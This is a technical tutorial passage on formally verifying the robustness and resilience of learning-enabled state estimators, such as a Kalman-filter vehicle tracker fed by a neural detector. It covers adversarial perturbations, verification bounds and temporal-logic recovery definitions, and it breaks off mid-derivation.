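# Formal Verification of Robustness in Robot State Estimation with Learned Perception

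## How a robot estimates its state from a learned sensor

State estimation means inferring quantities such as position and velocity from a sequence of imperfect measurements. Robots need these quantities to steer, avoid collisions and follow moving objects, but can rarely read them directly from a single sensor. A camera, for example, outputs millions of brightness values, from which the robot must infer its position. Many robots therefore pass their sensor data through a neural network, a function with many parameters that engineers fit to example data. An older and much simpler algorithm, usually some form of Kalman filter, then combines the network's outputs over time. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) call this combination a "learning-enabled state estimation system" in *Formal Verification of Robustness and Resilience of Learning-Enabled State Estimation Systems*.

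Subtle changes to an image can change the network's output completely. Formal verification of robustness either proves mathematically that image changes up to a stated size cannot push the estimate off by more than a stated tolerance, or finds a concrete case in which they do. A related property is resilience, which means that the estimate returns to an acceptable value after it has gone wrong.

A robot may estimate its own state or the state of something it watches. In *Legged Robot State Estimation With Invariant Extended Kalman Filter*, Youm, Oh and colleagues combine a neural network with a Kalman filter variant for nonlinear motion to estimate how a walking robot moves, using sensors in its body rather than a camera. In *UAV-Based Intelligent Traffic Surveillance System* (2025), a detector finds vehicles in drone footage and a Kalman filter links the detections into tracks. Vehicle tracking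 is easier to follow step by step, so the example below is a tracker that follows one car from the air.

### One measurement, from image to estimate

For each new camera frame, the software picks out small windows in which something appears to have moved, and a neural network classifies each window as containing a vehicle or not. Each window classified as containing a vehicle becomes a candidate detection, which is a pair of image coordinates. A busy road produces many candidates in a single frame, and the coordinates alone do not identify the car the tracker is supposed to follow.

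Data association compares the candidate detections with the position that the filter predicted for the current frame and selects one or none. The selected detection becomes the measurement, which the filter combines with the prediction to update its estimate of the car's position and velocity.

The tracker also starts its next prediction from that estimate, so the estimate influences which detection it selects next. Because a wrong selection now changes which selections count as plausible later, nobody can judge the tracker one frame at a time.

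### The Kalman filter

The filter rests on two assumptions about the world. The true state at each step equals a matrix F times the previous true state, plus random disturbance with zero mean and covariance Q. The measurement equals a matrix H times the true state, plus random measurement noise with zero mean and covariance R. (A covariance is the many-variable version of a variance: its diagonal entries give the spread of each quantity, and the other entries give how the quantities vary together.)

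The car's state has four numbers, two for position and two for velocity. F adds the velocity to the position once per frame and leaves the velocity unchanged. H keeps the two position entries and drops the velocity, because the network outputs only positions.

At step k the filter begins with a prediction:

ŝₖ = F sₖ₋₁

P̂ₖ = F Pₖ₋₁ Fᵀ + Q

Here sₖ₋₁ is the previous estimate and Pₖ₋₁ its covariance, the filter's own measure of uncertainty. The hat marks a predicted value, and ᵀ denotes the transpose of a matrix. Adding Q makes the uncertainty larger, since the car may have braked or turned since the last frame. Once a measurement zₖ is available, the filter performs its update:

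yₖ = zₖ − H ŝₖ

Sₖ = H P̂ₖ Hᵀ + R

Kₖ = P̂ₖ Hᵀ Sₖ⁻¹

sₖ = ŝₖ + Kₖ yₖ

Pₖ = (I − Kₖ H) P̂ₖ

The vector yₖ is the innovation, the gap between the measurement and the predicted measurement, and Sₖ is its covariance. Kₖ is the Kalman gain, which sets how far the innovation moves the estimate, and I is the identity matrix. The more uncertain the prediction is relative to the measurement noise R, the higher the gain and the further the estimate moves from the prediction toward the new detection. No sensor measures the velocity, but the update corrects it too, because P̂ₖ includes the covariance between position and velocity errors.

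In these equations, the measurement zₖ appears only in the formulas for yₖ and sₖ. The gain and the covariance depend on F, H, Q, R and the starting uncertainty, not on the network's output. So a wrong detection, once accepted, moves the estimate but leaves the covariance as small as a correct one would. The covariance is a fair measure of the error if the noise behaves as the model assumes. An attacker who chooses the error deliberately violates that assumption, and a small covariance is then no evidence of a good estimate.

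Even without an attacker, the designer chooses the values of Q and R. *UAV-Based Intelligent Traffic Surveillance System* sets them by cross-validation on real traffic data.

### A worked step

In one dimension with F = H = Q = R = 1, the state is a single position that drifts at random, and the sensor measures it directly with noise of the same variance as the drift.

Suppose the variance after some update is 1. The next predicted variance is 1 + 1 = 2, the gain is 2/(2 + 1) = 0.667, and the variance after the update is (1 − 0.667) × 2 = 0.667. The next round gives a predicted variance of 1.667 and a gain of 0.625, and the round after that gives 1.625 and 0.619. The variance and gain are converging. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) states more generally that, with constant matrices and under suitable controllability and observability conditions, the covariance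 converges to a unique steady state.

To find it here, require that the predicted variance P̂ repeat itself from one step to the next:

P̂ = (1 − K) P̂ + 1, with K = P̂/(P̂ + 1)

Substituting the second formula into the first leaves P̂² − P̂ − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is (1 + √5)/2, or 1.618. The gain is 1.618/2.618 = 0.618. (The first number is the golden ratio. Byström, Lystad and Nyman (2010), in *Using Generalized Fibonacci Sequences for Solving the One-Dimensional LQR Problem*, credit Benavoli and colleagues with the link between this filter and the Fibonacci numbers.)

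Now suppose the filter predicts position 10 and the detection gives 12. The innovation is 2, and the new estimate is 10 + 0.618 × 2 = 11.24. If the car was actually at 10, about 62% of the detection error remains in the new estimate.

That share depends on Q. With Q = 0.01 and R still 1, the steady gain drops to about 0.095, and the same wrong detection moves the estimate by 0.19. *Causal adaptive intensity estimation for non-stationary point processes* (2026), a paper on estimating event rates, shows that when Q is much smaller than R, the gain is roughly the square root of Q/R. But a low gain also makes the filter equally slow to follow a correct detection when the car turns.

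### Which detection, and what happens when there is none

The update needs one measurement, and the network supplies many candidates. The tracker in Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking*, uses a common rule, the gated nearest neighbour. It takes the detection nearest to the predicted measurement and computes the distance between the two in units of the filter's own uncertainty:

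D = √( yᵀ S⁻¹ y )

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which in one dimension is the innovation divided by its standard deviation. The tracker accepts the detection if D is at most 2, and the region where a detection would pass is called the gate. Even if the noise model were exactly right, a two-dimensional gate of this size would reject about one correct detection in seven, so an empty gate is ordinary and not by itself a sign of attack.

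When no detection passes, the filter skips the update. The prediction becomes the estimate, and the predicted covariance becomes the covariance. Nothing has reduced the uncertainty, so Q is added again at the next step and the gate widens. The one-dimensional example, with a gate of 2, behaves like this:

| Missed updates in a row | Predicted variance | Gate half-width | Gain | Largest shift one accepted detection can cause |
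|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.618 | 3.24 | 0.618 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2.618 | 3.80 | 0.724 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 3.618 | 4.30 | 0.783 | 3.37 |
| 3 | 4.618 | 4.74 | 0.822 | 3.90 |

The last column is the gain multiplied by the half-width. After three misses, the filter accepts detections further from its prediction and gives them more weight, so the largest jump that one detection can cause nearly doubles. This jump grows faster for a car with unknown velocity, because uncertainty about velocity adds to uncertainty about position.

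The design makes sense because a car that has drifted from its predicted path will probably reappear inside a wider gate. But neighbouring cars will probably appear there too, and the nearest-neighbour rule cannot distinguish them from the tracked car. Sun and colleagues stop the tracker once the trace of the covariance (the sum of its diagonal entries) passes a preset value, since the search window can be unreasonably large by then.

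### Adversarial examples, and what the rest of the tracker absorbs

An adversarial example is an input that differs only slightly from one the network handles correctly but gets a different output. In the definition Sun and colleagues use, x₁ is a correctly labelled image, and x₂ is an adversarial example if ‖x₁ − x₂‖ₚ ≤ ε and the network assigns x₂ a different label. The double bars measure the difference between the two images, and ε is the largest difference allowed. With p = 2, the difference is the Euclidean distance over all pixel values, and with p = ∞, it is the largest change to any single pixel.

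Newer models still have this problem. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked OpenPilot, a production driver-assistance system, and YOLO, a widely used object detector. They report that driving perception remains vulnerable and that the defences they tried, including adversarial training, have both strengths and limits.

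For a tracker, flipping a yes to a no removes a detection, and flipping a no to a yes adds a false one. Neither error necessarily harms the estimate. In the one-dimensional filter at steady state, a false detection 5 units from the prediction lies outside the gate and has no effect. If the true detection disappears for one frame and nothing else is in the gate, the estimate equals the prediction, which is usually close for a car that keeps its speed. Even an accepted false detection moves the estimate by at most 2.00. Huang and colleagues show similarly that in a real tracker, however much an attacker can change the images at a given step, only detections in the search range can enter the estimate, and one can list them.

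Detection errors mislead a tracker when they persist or happen to match what the tracker expects. If the true detection vanishes while another car is inside the gate, the tracker accepts the other car. In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) found that attacks aimed only at the detector had to succeed more than 98% of the time to affect the tracks in autonomous driving, which no existing attack could do. An attack designed with the tracker in mind needed only a few frames and almost always worked. *Adversarial Tracking* (2026) likewise says that association may reject inconsistent detections, but persistent errors break up the tracks.

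The later verification work on vehicle tracking grew out of a study that Sun and colleagues presented at the 2020 IEEE International Conference on Robotics and Automation. They connected a tracker for aerial video, which used neural networks for detection and a Kalman filter for tracking, to DeepConcolic, a tool that generates test inputs to systematically exercise a network's internal parts. The tool distorted the images so that the network failed to detect vehicles. Each test distorted one to four consecutive frames, starting between the 5th and the 20th, on tracks of up to 30 steps. They chose consecutive frames because the tracker had proved more sensitive to runs of missing detections.

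Some distortions led the tracker well away from the original track. With others, the track drifted off and then converged back to the original, even though the network had failed as intended. Sun and colleagues attribute this recovery to the other components compensating for the network. The timing of the distortion also mattered. On one track, distorting frames 5 and 6 did more harm than distorting frames 11 and 12.

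They also found that distorting frames 9 and 10 of a track produced a larger deviation than distorting frames 9, 10 and 11. The paper attributes this to uncertainty in the components other than the networks and does not trace it further. The gating rule may explain it. An extra missed detection can leave the gate empty, so the filter runs on its prediction, which may keep it closer to the car than accepting a neighbouring detection would. Whatever the cause, testers cannot conclude from a tolerable result under the heaviest attack that lighter attacks are tolerable too.

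The evidence is a handful of illustrated tracks from one system, with no rates. It establishes that both effects occur, not how often.

### From testing to proof

Testing can find more cases like these, but it cannot cover every possible input. The detection network in this tracker takes windows of 21 × 21 pixels from four successive frames, or 1,764 values. If each value may stay the same or move up or down by one grey level, a single window has about 10⁸⁴¹ variants. *Robustness Verification on Learning-enabled Systems with Provable Guarantees*, a thesis on the subject, points out that a search that finds no adversarial example therefore does not guarantee that none exists.

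Formal verification uses an argument that covers all cases instead of testing a sample of them. It needs a model, which is a mathematical description of everything the system can do, and a property, which is a precise statement that should hold for all of that behaviour. The result is either a proof that the property holds or a counterexample, which is a specific input for which it fails. Engineers can learn from a counterexample, as Huang and colleagues did when they used theirs to redesign the tracker.

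The one-dimensional filter is small enough to verify by hand. Suppose the model is the steady-state update with gain 0.618, and the property is that a measurement error of at most 0.5 changes the estimate by at most 0.4. An error of size e changes the estimate by 0.618e, so the largest possible change is 0.309. This proves the property for every error in the range without testing individual values. If the tolerance were 0.3, the property would be false, with e = 0.5 as a counterexample.

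A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it decides every instance it accepts as input. Suppose a verifier rounds the gain up to 0.7 to save computation. Its bound is then 0.35, which proves the tolerance of 0.4 but cannot prove a tolerance of 0.32, although that one also holds. This verifier is sound but incomplete. If it instead rounded the gain down to 0.6, its bound would be 0.3 and it would declare the false property above proved, so it would be unsound.

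The exact reachable set of a neural network is the set of all outputs that can arise from a given set of inputs. This set is often impractical to compute, so verifiers usually compute a larger set that contains it. If the larger set stays within the tolerance, the exact set does too. The exact set may still be within the tolerance when the larger set is not, and an apparent counterexample taken from the larger set may be one that the real system can never produce, so engineers have to run it on the system to check.

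Soundness also applies only to the model, which may differ from the real system. The hand-made proof above assumes that the filter accepts the detection with or without the error, so it is valid for a filter without a gate but not for this one. For example, a correct detection may be 3.2 units from the prediction, just inside the gate of 3.24. The filter accepts it and moves the estimate by 1.98. An error of 0.5 can place the detection 3.7 units away, outside the gate, and the estimate then does not move. The error therefore changes the updated estimate by 1.98, more than six times the proof's bound of 0.309.

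## Specifying the perturbation, robustness and resilience

The hand-made proof for the one-dimensional filter took two numbers as given, a maximum measurement error of 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.4. To verify a real tracker, engineers must similarly specify which changed images the check must cover and which results they will accept. The proof holds only within that description.

The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) splits a robustness requirement into a precondition and a postcondition. Suppose a network labels an image c as a dog. The precondition is that the input is slightly brighter or darker than c, and the postcondition is that the network labels the input as a dog. The images that satisfy the precondition form the perturbation set.

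### The perturbation set

Most verification of neural networks has used an Lp ball, which contains every image within a distance ε of the original. The ball suits sensor noise, which disturbs each pixel separately, and attackers who can edit pixel values directly. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) points out that it suits robots less well, because a new viewpoint or a shadow alters many pixels together. A large enough ball may contain the resulting images, but it also contains a huge number of images that no such change could produce. The verifier must cover those too, which makes its bounds too loose to prove anything.

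For example, the detection network in the vehicle tracker has 1,764 input values (21 × 21 pixels in each of four frames). The table assumes grey levels from 0 to 255.

| Change to the window | Free parameters | Largest change to one pixel (L∞) | Euclidean size (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of 2 levels on every pixel | 1,764 | 2 | 84 |
| Everything brighter by 10 levels | 1 | 10 | 420 |
| A 5 × 5 patch in one frame turns from black to white | 25, plus its position | 255 | 1,275 |
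| A sharp vertical edge moves by one pixel in all four frames | 1 | 255 | 2,337 |

A person would hardly notice the moved edge, yet by Euclidean distance it is the largest change in the table. An L∞ ball wide enough to include it has a radius of 255, so it contains every possible image. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) describes this difficulty more generally, noting that changes that keep an image's meaning usually involve Lp distances too large for norm-based verifiers. Its method adds layers in front of the network that turn a few parameters, such as a change in brightness, into a changed image, so that an ordinary verifier can work on the parameters.

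Changing the brightness of every pixel in the window by the same whole number of levels, up to 10 in either direction, produces 21 images if no pixel reaches black or white. The L∞ ball with the same limit contains about 10²³³² images.

**Brightness and contrast.** *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) represents brightness by one additional input neuron whose value shifts every pixel. The same construction can combine this shift with independent noise on each pixel, which is closer to what a camera produces than either change alone. Contrast is harder to encode because it multiplies pixel values, and verifiers typically support only linear operations. The engineer must fix either the image or the contrast factor, so contrast and noise cannot both vary in a single query.

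The range of the parameter matters as much as its type. *VerifIoU* (2024) checks a network for runway images under brightness changes of up to 0.02. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about five grey levels out of 255, and a passing cloud can easily cause a larger change. When a network takes four frames at once, the specification can use one brightness parameter for the whole window, which assumes that the light stays the same across all four frames, or one per frame, which allows the light to change partway through, as when a cloud arrives.

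**Haze, contrast and blur.** *DeepCert* (2021) links several image changes to physical causes. Particles in the air scatter light and produce haze. A fixed aperture or extreme differences in brightness within a scene can compress the contrast. Blur comes from poor focus, or from grease or water droplets on the lens. *DeepCert* models blur by replacing each pixel with a weighted sum of its neighbours.

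*veriFIRE* (2026), a case study of a wildfire detector, uses the camera manufacturer's blur model instead. That model contains operations that current verifiers cannot handle, so the project trained a small network to imitate it and placed this network in front of the detector. The small network has four inputs: two spatial offsets, the target's brightness, and a blur parameter that varies with manufacturing. The proof therefore covers the network's approximation of the blur rather than the manufacturer's model. *veriFIRE* justifies this by describing the approximation error as negligible compared with the sensor's noise.

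**Camera movement.** The parameters are changes in the camera's position and its three rotation angles. Durand and colleagues let them vary within intervals and define the perturbation set as all the resulting images. In one example, the camera turns sideways by up to 10 degrees in front of a traffic sign. They assume that the scene is mostly flat, the lens distortion is known and no object hides the sign as the viewpoint changes. Parked vans seen from a low-flying drone would violate the flatness assumption.

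**Patches.** A patch set lets a small region take any values and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. It can represent a sticker, dirt on the lens or a few dead pixels, but not anything that affects the whole image. The verifier has to consider every position of the patch, and a 5 × 5 patch has 289 possible positions in a single 21 × 21 frame.

**Lost detections.** Huang and colleagues define their perturbation one stage later, at the detections. Their attacker alters an image window so that the network no longer reports the vehicle in it. The attack payoff is the size of the change needed, measured as an Lp distance, so despite the name, a lower payoff is better for the attacker. They also assume the attacker knows the filter's matrices F, H, Q and R.

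The tracker takes the detection nearest to its prediction, so an attacker must suppress every nearer detection to make it accept a more distant one. Suppose three detections lie inside the gate, at distances of 1, 3 and 4 pixels from the prediction, and suppressing them takes 3, 2 and 5 units of perturbation. Making the filter accept the most distant one takes 3 + 2 = 5 units, and emptying the gate takes 10. Huang and colleagues call this sum the combined payoff. The attacker has only a few possible outcomes at each step, so an exhaustive check of the tracker is conceivable.

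This set excludes false detections added by an attacker and correct detections whose coordinates are slightly off. Huang and colleagues exclude biased coordinates because existing control methods address them. That seems optimistic for a tracker with a gate, since even a small error can push a correct detection outside the gate, as in the one-dimensional example.

It also matters where the perturbation enters the software. Before a window reaches the network, the tracker aligns earlier frames with the current one to remove camera motion. Huang and colleagues list poor alignment among the main causes of false alarms, but a check that perturbs the finished window assumes the alignment worked.

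### What the output must satisfy

The usual robustness property for a classifier is that its label stays the same throughout the perturbation set. In the tracker, a window that the network classifies as containing a vehicle must keep that classification. The property compares the network's outputs with its output for the original image, so a network that misses a vehicle in every version of the window still satisfies it.

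A regression network outputs numbers, which nearly always change a little when the image is perturbed, so the property limits the size of the change. For example, it can require |f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ δ for each output, where x₀ is the original image and x is the perturbed one. The vehicle tracker uses such a network on windows that may hold several vehicles. The network takes patches of 45 × 45 pixels and returns a 15 × 15 map whose bright cells mark vehicles. Each cell covers 3 × 3 pixels, so a tolerance of one cell sideways lets the reported position move by about three pixels.

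Many detectors output a box around the object. The standard measure of agreement between two boxes is intersection over union, the area they share divided by the area they cover together. For a 10 × 10 pixel box, slightly larger than the vehicles in the aerial footage, a sideways shift of 3 pixels leaves a shared area of 70 and a combined area of 130, a ratio of 0.54. A shift of 4 pixels lowers the ratio to 0.43. A threshold of 0.5 therefore allows a shift of just over 3 pixels for this box, but 33 pixels for a 100 × 100 box. An overlap threshold suits a test of detection quality, but someone who needs a position error in metres has to convert the threshold separately for each box size.

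For a robot that locates itself, the output is a pose, meaning its position and orientation. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes local robustness from bounded pose error. Earlier verification of pose estimators could establish only local robustness, which means that the output changes little around one given image. If the estimate for that image is already 2 metres off, and a verifier proves that perturbations move it by at most 0.1 metres, the robot may still be 2.1 metres from where it believes it is. A bounded pose error is a much stronger property because it limits the distance from the true pose.

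Controllers need the stronger property. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) notes that control methods with safety guarantees usually assume a bound on perception error rather than derive it. Unless someone proves that the network's error stays within that bound, the controller's guarantee depends on an unverified assumption.

### Deriving the tolerance from the task

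A robot drives toward a wall at 2 metres per second and starts to brake when it estimates that the wall is 3 metres away. Braking at 2 metres per second squared takes v²/2a = 1 metre, and a reaction delay of 0.2 seconds adds 0.4 metres. If the estimate is exact, the robot stops 1.6 metres from the wall. If the designers reserve 0.5 metres of this for wheel slip, the estimate may be wrong by at most 1.1 metres.

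The tolerance limits only errors that make the wall seem farther away, since errors that make it seem closer stop the robot early. It also depends on speed. At 3 metres per second, braking and delay use up 2.85 of the 3 metres, which is more than the reserve allows. Even a perfectly accurate network would not make that speed safe, so the robot has to brake earlier.

The limit on the estimate has to be converted into a limit on the network's output. With the one-dimensional filter's steady gain of 0.618, and ignoring the gate, a single measurement can be off by up to 1.1/0.618 = 1.78 metres. If the same error recurs in every frame, the estimate gradually takes on the full error, so the limit for each measurement falls to 1.1 metres.

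The aerial tracker's task is instead to stay on the right car. If another car is 12 pixels from the tracked one, a prediction that is more than 6 pixels off in that direction is closer to the other car, and the nearest-neighbour rule selects the wrong detection. Six pixels is therefore a natural tolerance in that scene, and the tolerance shrinks in denser traffic.

Huang and colleagues set their tolerances empirically rather than deriving them in this way, and suggest that users choose values from reference data that meet their own requirements. Their example allows a total deviation of 120 over 20 steps and a deviation of 1 at the end. They also measure deviation over the filter's whole state, so the measure, as written, adds positions in pixels to velocities in pixels per frame. A tolerance derived from clearance or spacing would need to use only the position entries.

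### Two optimisation problems

Properties of a track concern a sequence of estimates. Huang and colleagues compare the original track, which the tracker produces without an attack, with an attacked one. The deviation at step k is

dₖ = ‖sₖ − s̃ₖ‖ₚ

where sₖ is the original estimate and s̃ₖ the attacked one. They use p = 2. The original track is the reference even where it differs from the car's true path. The attack takes place between steps l and u, and the track ends at step e.

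For robustness, they solve this problem over all attacked tracks:

minimise the combined payoff between l and u

subject to d₀ + d₁ + … + dₑ > ε_robustness

The solution is the cheapest attack that pushes the accumulated deviation past the tolerance. For resilience, the problem is:

minimise the peak deviation

subject to dₑ > ε_resilience

This finds the smallest peak among the tracks that have not recovered by the end, without including the attacker's cost.

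Both problems search for the mildest failure because a guarantee must rule out every failure below some level. The verifier compares the minimum with a threshold θ, which sets how much the system must withstand. This threshold is chosen separately from the tolerance ε, which sets what counts as damage. If the smallest damaging attack is larger than θ, no attack of size θ or less can cause the damage. If the smallest peak among unrecovered tracks exceeds θ, every track whose peak stays at or below θ recovers by the end. Maximising the attack size would not help, since an attacker can always use a larger attack than necessary.

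Two six-step tracks show how the properties come apart. The cumulative tolerance is 30 and the final tolerance is 1.

| | Track A | Track B |
|---|---|---|
| Deviations | 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0, 30, 12, 5, 2, 0.5 |
| Accumulated deviation | 21 | 49.5 |
| Peak deviation | 4 | 30 |
| Final deviation | 4 | 0.5 |
| Robust (total at most 30) | Yes | No |
| Resilient (final at most 1) | No | Yes |

Track A strays only a little but does not return, while Track B makes one large jump, perhaps to a car in the opposite lane, and then returns. Huang and colleagues show a real example of each from the aerial footage.

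Suppose an attacker can produce only these two tracks, and that A requires a perturbation of size 7 and B one of size 3. Only B breaks the cumulative tolerance, so the robustness minimum is 3. The tracker is robust for a budget of θ = 2 but not for θ = 5. Only A fails to recover, so the resilience minimum is its peak, 4. For θ = 3, every track with a peak of at most 3 is guaranteed to recover, but this guarantee is nearly useless because only the original track has such a small peak. B recovers from a peak of 30. Recovery is certain below the resilience minimum, but larger deviations may or may not be recoverable.

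A limit on the cumulative sum can fail a track merely for running longer, and it can pass one with a large error in a single frame. If track A continued at a deviation of 4, its total would be 29 after eight steps and 33 after nine, so it would stop being robust although its behaviour had not changed. A track with deviations of 0, 29, 0, 0, 0 and 0 pixels would pass. For collision avoidance, a limit on each step fits the task better. Huang and colleagues use such a limit when they illustrate the difference between the two properties.

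Their definitions also leave some details unsettled. The formula for the peak covers only the steps from l to u, but in the case study several peaks equal the deviation at the end of the track, long after the attack. The reported peaks therefore appear to cover the whole track, as in the table above. The algorithm divides the combined payoff by the length of the attack, whereas the definition uses the plain sum. For a fixed attack window, this only rescales θ, but a reader comparing attacks of different lengths needs to know whether a value was divided by the length.

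A more serious problem is that the payoffs are only upper limits on the size of the smallest image change that would fool the network. Huang and colleagues compute them with DeepFool and DeepConcolic, which search for such a change but may miss a smaller one. They acknowledge that a more advanced attack could alter the result. Claiming that no attacker can succeed with a perturbation smaller than θ would require a lower limit, which only a sound verifier for the network can supply.

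### One-step networks and software engineering

Huang and colleagues conclude that robustness and resilience coincide for a network that turns one image into one output. With a single step, the accumulated deviation equals the final deviation, so the two constraints match. The objectives match only because Huang and colleagues also equate the peak deviation with the size of the image change, reasoning that the image change is the only disturbance. If the peak deviation still meant the change in the output, the resilience problem would be to find the smallest output change above the tolerance, which is the tolerance itself.

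The result makes sense without the algebra, because a network that answers once has no later step in which to recover. Huang and colleagues nevertheless find it counter-intuitive. They suggest, but do not develop, the idea of treating the network's layers as successive steps. Robustness would then mean that the whole sequence of layers does not diverge, and resilience would mean that the values inside a particular layer do not diverge.

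Software engineers use "robustness" and "resilience" differently. Huang and colleagues report that the international standard vocabulary for systems and software engineering relates robustness to correct operation despite invalid inputs, and does not define resilience. An adversarial image has the right size and format, so it is a valid input. A program that rejects damaged image files without crashing is robust in the software engineering sense, even if a change of one grey level makes its network miss a car. Other work that Huang and colleagues cite describes resilient software as able to withstand the failure of a critical component and recover promptly. The resilience problem above covers disturbed images but not broken components, such as a filter with a missing matrix entry. Huang and colleagues leave component failures to future work.

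### Deadlines for recovery

Checking the deviation only at the end of a track is a weak test of recovery, because the estimate may drift close to the original track by chance just as the recording stops. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, instead require a system to recover by a deadline (recoverability) and then stay recovered (durability).

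Their definition uses signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that vary over time. For a condition φ, such as "the deviation is at most 1", it reads:

R(φ) = ¬φ U[0,α] G[0,β) φ

The symbol ¬ means "not", U means "until" and G means "always". If φ is false, the formula requires it to become true within time α and then remain true for time β. The result also has a numerical value, the pair (α − t_rec, t_dur − β), where t_rec is the time until recovery and t_dur is how long the recovery lasts. If both numbers are positive, the system met both requirements with time to spare.

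If track B continues for two more steps with deviations of 0.5 and 9, it violates the condition at the second step, satisfies it again at the sixth and violates it at the eighth, so t_rec is 4 and t_dur is 2. With a deadline of 5 and a required duration of 1, the pair is (1, 1) and the track is resilient. With a deadline of 3, the pair is (−1, 1) because the recovery comes one step late. The track would pass the test from Huang and colleagues if the recording ended after six or seven steps, but fail if it ended after eight. In the aerial footage, which has 1.25 frames per second, a deadline of five frames is four seconds.

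Pairs of numbers do not always have an obvious order. Chen and colleagues rank (1, 1) above (−2, 3) because a system with (1, 1) meets both requirements, while one with (−2, 3) has better durability but recovers too late. *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) uses the same ranking to compare control strategies.

Only the first recovery after a violation counts toward R(φ). Suppose the deviation becomes acceptable for one step, becomes unacceptable again, and then becomes acceptable permanently. The track fails R(φ) because the first recovery was too short. It would satisfy a looser condition, which control engineers call stability, if the later recovery began before the deadline.

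In one simulation by Chen and colleagues, a drone delivers packages and must stay at least 1.5 metres from the nearest building. The load makes it spiral as it climbs, and it repeatedly breaks the limit. With α and β both set to 4 seconds, one of the two worst values is (−0.25, 5.8). In that episode the drone regained its distance after 4.25 seconds, 0.25 too late, and then kept it for 9.8 seconds, 5.8 longer than required. The other worst value, (4, −4), comes from the last instant of the simulation, when no time remains to demonstrate durability. Where a recording is too short to evaluate a condition, Chen and colleagues repeat its final value, and they warn that this can overstate either quantity. A verifier should therefore let each track run for at least α + β steps after the disturbance. *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows that α + β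 steps are enough for requirements of this form.

*An STREL-based Formulation of Spatial Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang and Chen, 2025) measures recovery and its persistence as distances along a route rather than durations. For a vehicle that loses track of its position in a tunnel, requiring recovery within 50 metres may be more useful than setting a deadline in seconds.

Ban Kirigin, Comer and colleagues (2024), in *Technical Report*, define a time-bounded form of resilience for systems that make plans. A plan is (n, a, b)-resilient if the system can still reach its goal within a + b time units despite up to n disruptions, all of which occur in the first a units, leaving the last b units for recovery. Their running example is a researcher who must reach a conference despite delayed flights. After each disruption, the researcher may choose a new plan, which must withstand the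 remaining disruptions. Ban Kirigin and colleagues regard this replanning as the difference between resilience and robustness.

By that standard, a plain Kalman filter is hardly resilient, because it follows the same equations whatever happens. Track B recovers because the right car happens to lie inside the gate again. A tracker that detected the loss and searched the whole image for its car would come closer to what Ban Kirigin and colleagues mean by resilience.

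*Resilience in labeled real-time automata* (2026) counts events instead of time and sets a stricter test of what counts as normal. After a fault and a number of further events, everything the system might do next must also be possible from some state it could have reached without a fault, and an observer must be unable to distinguish the two histories. Applied to a tracker, this test would catch a case that comparing positions misses. An attacked track may return to the right position but keep a wider gate than the original, and so accept a neighbouring car that the original would have rejected.

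### Resilience as the largest tolerable disturbance

Other researchers use "resilience" for something close to what Huang and colleagues call robustness. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Dynamical Systems* (2024) defines it as the largest disturbance under which a system still satisfies its specification. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (Das, Monir and colleagues, 2026) extends the definition from discrete time to continuous time. The specification may or may not include a deadline for recovery.

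In this literature, robustness is the margin by which a particular signal satisfies a condition. If the deviation must never exceed 5, track A has a robustness of 1 because its largest deviation is 4, and track B has a robustness of −25 because its largest deviation is 30. Neither number measures how much an attacker had to perturb the input.

Das and colleagues let the disturbance act on the system's motion and limit its size at every instant, whereas the combined payoff adds up changes to images. Many small changes can therefore exhaust an attacker's budget under the combined payoff but not under Das and colleagues' definition, which limits each instant separately.

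The two definitions give the same boundary for a single update of the one-dimensional filter without a gate. With a gain of 0.618 and a tolerance of 0.4, the largest tolerable measurement error is 0.4/0.618, or about 0.65. Das and colleagues would call that number the filter's resilience. Huang and colleagues would call it the limit of the filter's robustness if they measured the attack by the size of the measurement error.

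## Proving bounds on the perception network's output

The attack payoffs in the study by Huang and colleagues are only upper bounds on the smallest image change that hides a vehicle. A sound verifier can provide lower bounds because it bounds the network's output for every image in the perturbation set.

Most image networks alternate between linear steps, which compute weighted sums of their inputs, and nonlinear steps, which apply a fixed function to each sum. The most common such function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Linear steps are easy to bound, but ReLUs make the network as a whole difficult to bound because each behaves in one of two ways depending on the sign of its input.

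This network has two inputs, both between 0 and 1, and two ReLUs:

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The inputs could be the grey levels of two pixels and f a detection score. The requirement is f ≥ −0.25.

### Intervals and straight lines

Interval propagation computes a lower and an upper bound at each step. Here x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1. After the ReLUs, the ranges are 0 to 2 and 0 to 1. The smallest difference these ranges allow is 0 − 1, so f ≥ −1.

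This bound is sound but loose. The first ReLU outputs 0 only when both inputs are 0, and the second outputs 1 only when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so no input produces both values. The bound allows for both at once because the intervals contain no information about which input produced which value. The looseness usually grows from layer to layer. But the calculation takes little more computation than running the network twice, so developers can repeat it throughout training. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025), a report on the annual competition for verification tools, lists interval propagation among the training methods intended to make a network easier to verify.

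Linear relaxation keeps each intermediate value as an expression in the inputs. The first ReLU never receives a negative number, so it outputs x₁ + x₂. The second receives z = x₁ − x₂, which can have either sign, and verifiers call such a ReLU unstable. Between −1 and 1 its graph lies on or below the straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), so ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2. Substituting this gives

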